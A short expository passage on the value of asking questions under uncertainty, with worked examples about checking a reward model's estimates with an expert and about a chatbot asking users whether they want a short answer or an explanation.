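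A question is worth asking if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the effort of asking. In the earlier example, a developer who ignores uncertainty would choose A and expect a reward of 2.0. If an expert could reveal A's true value first, the developer would keep A if that value was above 1.6 and switch to B otherwise, for an average reward of 2.4. The expert's check is therefore worth up to 0.4 for a single answer, and far more if the result will also improve the reward model's scores for thousands of similar answers. For a cautious developer who would have chosen B, the gain is 0.8.

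When the doubt comes from differences in taste, the user is the person to ask. Suppose 80% of users want a short answer and 20% want an explanation. A chatbot that always gives the short answer satisfies only the 80%. Asking which they prefer could satisfy everyone, but it interrupts every user to help the 20%. If a suitable answer is worth 1 and an unsuitable one 0, asking is better on average only when the interruption takes away less than 0.2 of that value per user. For the jumper, a short answer followed by an offer to explain would probably work better than asking first.
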